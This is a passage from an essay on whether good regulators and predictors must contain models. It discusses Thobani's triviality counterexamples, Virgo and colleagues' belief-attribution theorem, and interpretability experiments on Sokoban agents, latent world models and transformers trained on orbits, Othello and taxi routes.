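In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, a 2024 preprint, Imran Thobani argues that the theorems people cite in favour of models rely on definitions that are far too permissive. He finds things that satisfy a definition even though nobody would call them models. His example for the good regulator theorem is golf on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. Its constant angle counts as a function of the hole's location, so it meets the theorem's definition of a model, but it models nothing.

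The internal model principle requires more. In the general version that Thobani examines, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state, and different states of the environment must correspond to different states of the controller. His counterexample is a bicycle with front suspension. The terrain is the environment, the spring is the controller, and regulation counts as perfect when the ground is level. Suppose the ground rises by 0.8 units, then by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then stays flat. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match the terrain's one for one and change in an equally regular way. But they match only because the ground keeps pressing on the spring. If the rider lifts the bicycle, the spring's length no longer depends on the terrain.

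A defender could require the match to continue after the controller and the environment lose contact. Thobani replies with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock also contains a clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions. The rock's location shows which wave came first, and the clock shows how many have come since, so together they determine the present wave. The wave is high when the rock is on the beach at an even tick or on the seabed at an odd tick, and low otherwise. When the rock's states are grouped this way, they satisfy the definition with no further contact, although the rock doesn't use them.

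Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and they would need an endless list of which states belong to which group. This is unconvincing for his own example, since anyone who can count the ticks only needs to check whether the count is even. The argument is stronger if the waves follow a complicated pattern, because then whoever worked out the groups would be doing the modelling.

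His own proposal is the prediction standard. A model must contain variables that an agent can use to predict something in the world, and the agent must be able to exploit the link between the two to succeed at a task. He suspects that a model may also need to run "offline", without constant input, but thinks a limited ability to do so might be enough.

The best reply is that a theorem about regulators needs to cover only things that regulate. The rock has no effect on the waves, and the bicycle becomes level because the ground does. Thobani acknowledges that his argument does not depend on whether the "controller" does anything interesting. Requiring the controller to cause the success excludes both examples but not the integrator. Resetting z to zero would let the sunny room warm up until the integrator had rebuilt its value, so the stored value helps explain why the temperature stays on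 target.

This reply answers the charge of triviality for the linear form of the internal model principle, but not for Conant and Ashby's theorem. In the three-by-three example, a regulator stuck on r₃ could cause the best outcome in every state and still contain no information. The reply also doesn't justify the conclusions that people draw from these theorems. Thobani cites a 2013 paper that treats the good regulator theorem as proof that the brain needs a model, meaning something that can simulate possible futures, which an integrator cannot do.

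### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Thobani notes that one can also respond to a triviality argument by accepting that the concept is broader than it seemed. Virgo and colleagues come close to this by allowing an observer to attribute beliefs to any good regulator, even a doorstop. On their account, a model is part of a description that the observer may choose to adopt.

A small example shows how the proof works. A room can be cold, mild or warm, and a switch controls its heater. In a normal room, "up" is the right position, but in some rooms the wiring is reversed and "down" is right. Each hour, the right position makes the room one step warmer (or keeps it warm), and the wrong position makes it one step colder. A controller then reads the thermometer, leaves the switch alone if the room is warm, and flips it otherwise. Its task is to keep the room from ever being cold.

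In the terms of Virgo and colleagues, the good set G contains every combination of controller and room in which the task is being met. The controller is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R of combinations with three properties: it is not empty, it lies inside G, and it is forward-closed, which means that the system never leaves it. Here the largest such set contains six combinations:

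| Switch | States of the room from which it will never be cold |
|---|---|
| Up | Warm and normal, warm and reversed, mild and normal |
| Down | Warm and normal, warm and reversed, mild and reversed |

An observer attributes beliefs to the controller by reading each row of this table as what the controller takes to be possible. When the switch is up, the observer describes the controller as believing that the room is either warm, or mild with normal wiring.

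The observer must then check that these beliefs update correctly. For every state the controller considers possible, the observer works out which states its action could lead to and discards those that do not fit the new reading. The controller must consider all the remaining states possible next. Suppose the switch is up and the thermometer reads mild. Only a warm room with reversed wiring could have become mild, so the room is now mild and reversed. The controller flips the switch down, and the row for "down" includes that state.

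Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs pass this check in general exactly when R is forward-closed. Their main theorem, 3.4, adds that R lies inside G exactly when the controller believes in every state that its goal is being met, and that R is non-empty exactly when the controller's beliefs allow at least one possibility in some state. A device is therefore a good regulator if and only if it is one "from its own point of view", as the observer describes it.

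The rule allows the belief attributed to the controller to discard information. If the switch is up and the thermometer reads warm, a careful reasoner would conclude that the wiring is normal, but the controller leaves the switch up and its attributed belief still allows for reversed wiring.

Now suppose the switch is stuck in the up position. It is still a good regulator by the definition, because it succeeds if the wiring is normal and the room starts mild or warm. It has only one state, so the observer must describe it as always believing that the wiring is normal and the room is not cold. The observer attributes a more definite belief about the wiring to the stuck switch, which has never tested it, than to the controller that does. This is because the attributed beliefs are the conditions under which a device succeeds, and the stuck switch succeeds under narrower conditions.

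This interpretation is trivial, like the doorstop's. Virgo and colleagues contrast such cases with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Their theorem can cover all good regulators without the extra assumptions of earlier theorems only because it allows trivial models as well as substantial ones, and it does not distinguish between the two.

The observer also chooses R, and the beliefs attributed to the controller depend on that choice. If R contains only "up, warm and normal" and "down, warm and reversed", the same working controller counts as certain about the wiring. Both descriptions are valid. Virgo and colleagues accept this but maintain that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

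Here they differ from Thobani, who wants predictions that explain why an agent succeeds. In the theorem, the observer derives the beliefs from the agent's success, so citing those beliefs to explain the success would be circular. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete time steps, and according to the paper, it is not obvious how to extend it to systems with randomness. An earlier result by Baltieri and colleagues linked the internal model principle's notion of a model to the attribution of beliefs, but they had to assume that the controller can fully observe what it regulates.

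### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can test the prediction standard by looking inside trained systems. They often use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that learned the game by a model-free method over 250 million steps. The network had no built-in transition function or planning procedure.

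The researchers guessed that the network might represent a plan square by square, recording for each square which way a box would next be pushed off it and from which side the player would next step onto it. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's internal activity. After training on 3,000 episodes of play, the probes were tested on 1,000 more and did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network's activity held information that the probes could not read from the board alone. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the plan that the probes read out became more accurate during the wait.

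A network may contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. They built 200 levels where the player could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added patterns from the probes to the network's activity, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. They counted a trial as a success if the network solved the level by the long route, and repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

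| Where they added the pattern | Long walk, probe pattern | Long walk, random pattern | Long push, probe pattern | Long push, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

On the long walk, the results varied between random patterns, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. The contrast is clearest for pushes at layer 3, where the network's behaviour plainly depends on the plan.

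A planned route is still only a list of intended moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network of the same design produces such a route. It identifies 59 channels, or layers of the network's internal grid, that mark where boxes and the player will go. The weights connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and so encode how each move changes a position. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge. The paper describes the connecting weights as part of a learned transition model.

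Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on boards of ten by ten squares, but the researchers used their understanding of its weights to extend its abilities. After they strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a level of forty by forty.

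This is good evidence that a network trained with a model-free method can still meet the prediction standard. The term "model-free" describes how the network learned and is a poor guide to how it chooses its moves.

It is much weaker evidence for the necessity claim. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same features in four more networks, but all five had the same design and learned the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents learn to plan in general. More findings like these would show only that this kind of training tends to produce models. The networks also fail some levels, so they are not optimal players, and studying them does not directly test a claim about optimal policies.

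Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) make a more ambitious claim for model-free learning in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained an agent in the game Crafter, changed one detail of a situation at a time, and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They conclude that the estimates contain an implicit world model. But an estimate can vary sensibly with a detail without any prediction of the next state. For example, the finished Q-learning table for the heated room has a higher value for a warm room than for a cold one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agent has information about its situation than that it predicts what will happen next.

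### World models that predict badly

Conversely, an agent can have a part that its designers call a world model but that predicts poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined three systems that learn to predict in an internal code instead of in images. They used three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching with a jointed arm.

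They call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must have different codes, and predicting the next code must give the same result as letting the environment take a step and then encoding the new state. To measure how well each model met the second condition, they gave it a starting point and a recorded series of actions, let it predict ahead without further observations, and compared its predictions with the codes for the states that actually followed.

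Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. With a camera image as input, predictions for the cart and pole drifted from reality within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Part of the trouble was that the internal codes captured velocity less accurately than position. Positions read from the codes had errors of 0% to 7% of those of an uninformative baseline in most cases, while the errors for velocities were 3% to 22%.

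Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these systems' policy and value networks may compensate for the faulty predictions. The third system, LeWM, has no such networks and must choose actions by planning with its predictions, which were not accurate enough for it to do well. So the tasks could be solved without a faithful model, though not by planning alone.

This is evidence against the idea that a successful system must have an accurate model of the whole environment. The successful systems may still have had useful models, since a model can mispredict states and still give correct values, as the work on value equivalence showed. Faithfulness is also a demanding standard because the code must preserve the full state, including anything irrelevant to the task.

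### Good predictions without the law behind them

Other experiments study systems whose only task is to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. The simulations followed Newton's laws, so the researchers asked whether the network had learned anything like those laws.

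Vafa and colleagues give a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and see how it generalizes. A network that had organized its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them. In one test, they trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They obtained a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. They obtained Newton's law each time from a comparison system that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

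They found a similar gap in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves from game transcripts chose a legal move at least about 90% of the time. The researchers then labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, trained the networks further on a few labelled examples, and gave each network two scores, each with a maximum of 1. The first measured how far it gave the same answer to transcripts that lead to the same board, and the second how far it gave different answers to transcripts that lead to different boards. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An identical network that had not first been trained to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so that training had not helped.

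The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues had one reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but the legal moves right. Wentworth's theorem makes this less surprising. A network that only has to predict the next move doesn't need to keep the full board to handle varied tasks or make up for lost evidence, because it has a single task and can use the whole transcript every time.

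These results are potential counterexamples to the claim that every good predictor learns the law behind its data, and a single sound counterexample would refute it. But it is hard to show that a network lacks something. An earlier study led by Vafa, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), illustrates the difficulty. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks planned routes well, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs looked little like the real one, and performance broke down when they forced detours. The researchers concluded that the networks' implicit maps were incoherent.

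In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside one of these networks. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they edited that activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the right move from the new position.

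The network made errors because it lost track of where it was on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the current position weakens until the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful detours rose from 63% to 72%. This suggests that the map guiding the network's behaviour is largely right, even though the map one would recover from that behaviour is wrong. The network therefore meets the prediction standard but fails the recovery standard.

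The same researchers found little trace of a map in networks trained on the shortest routes. In one network, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections. This network shows how much the result depends on the training data, but it isn't an example of general success without a map, because it failed every detour test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) revisit the planetary example in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that the original network failed partly because it received positions as 7,000 separate labels per coordinate, with nothing to indicate which labels were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stabilise the predictions. When the resulting network was given a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted a Keplerian ellipse and continued the curve, but when it was given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations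 of Newton's forces.

Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on whether a model is necessary, because it produced two different solutions to the same task. An ellipse is a good basis for predicting a planet's path around a single sun, but it contains no forces and would be of little use for predicting what would happen after a second sun arrived.
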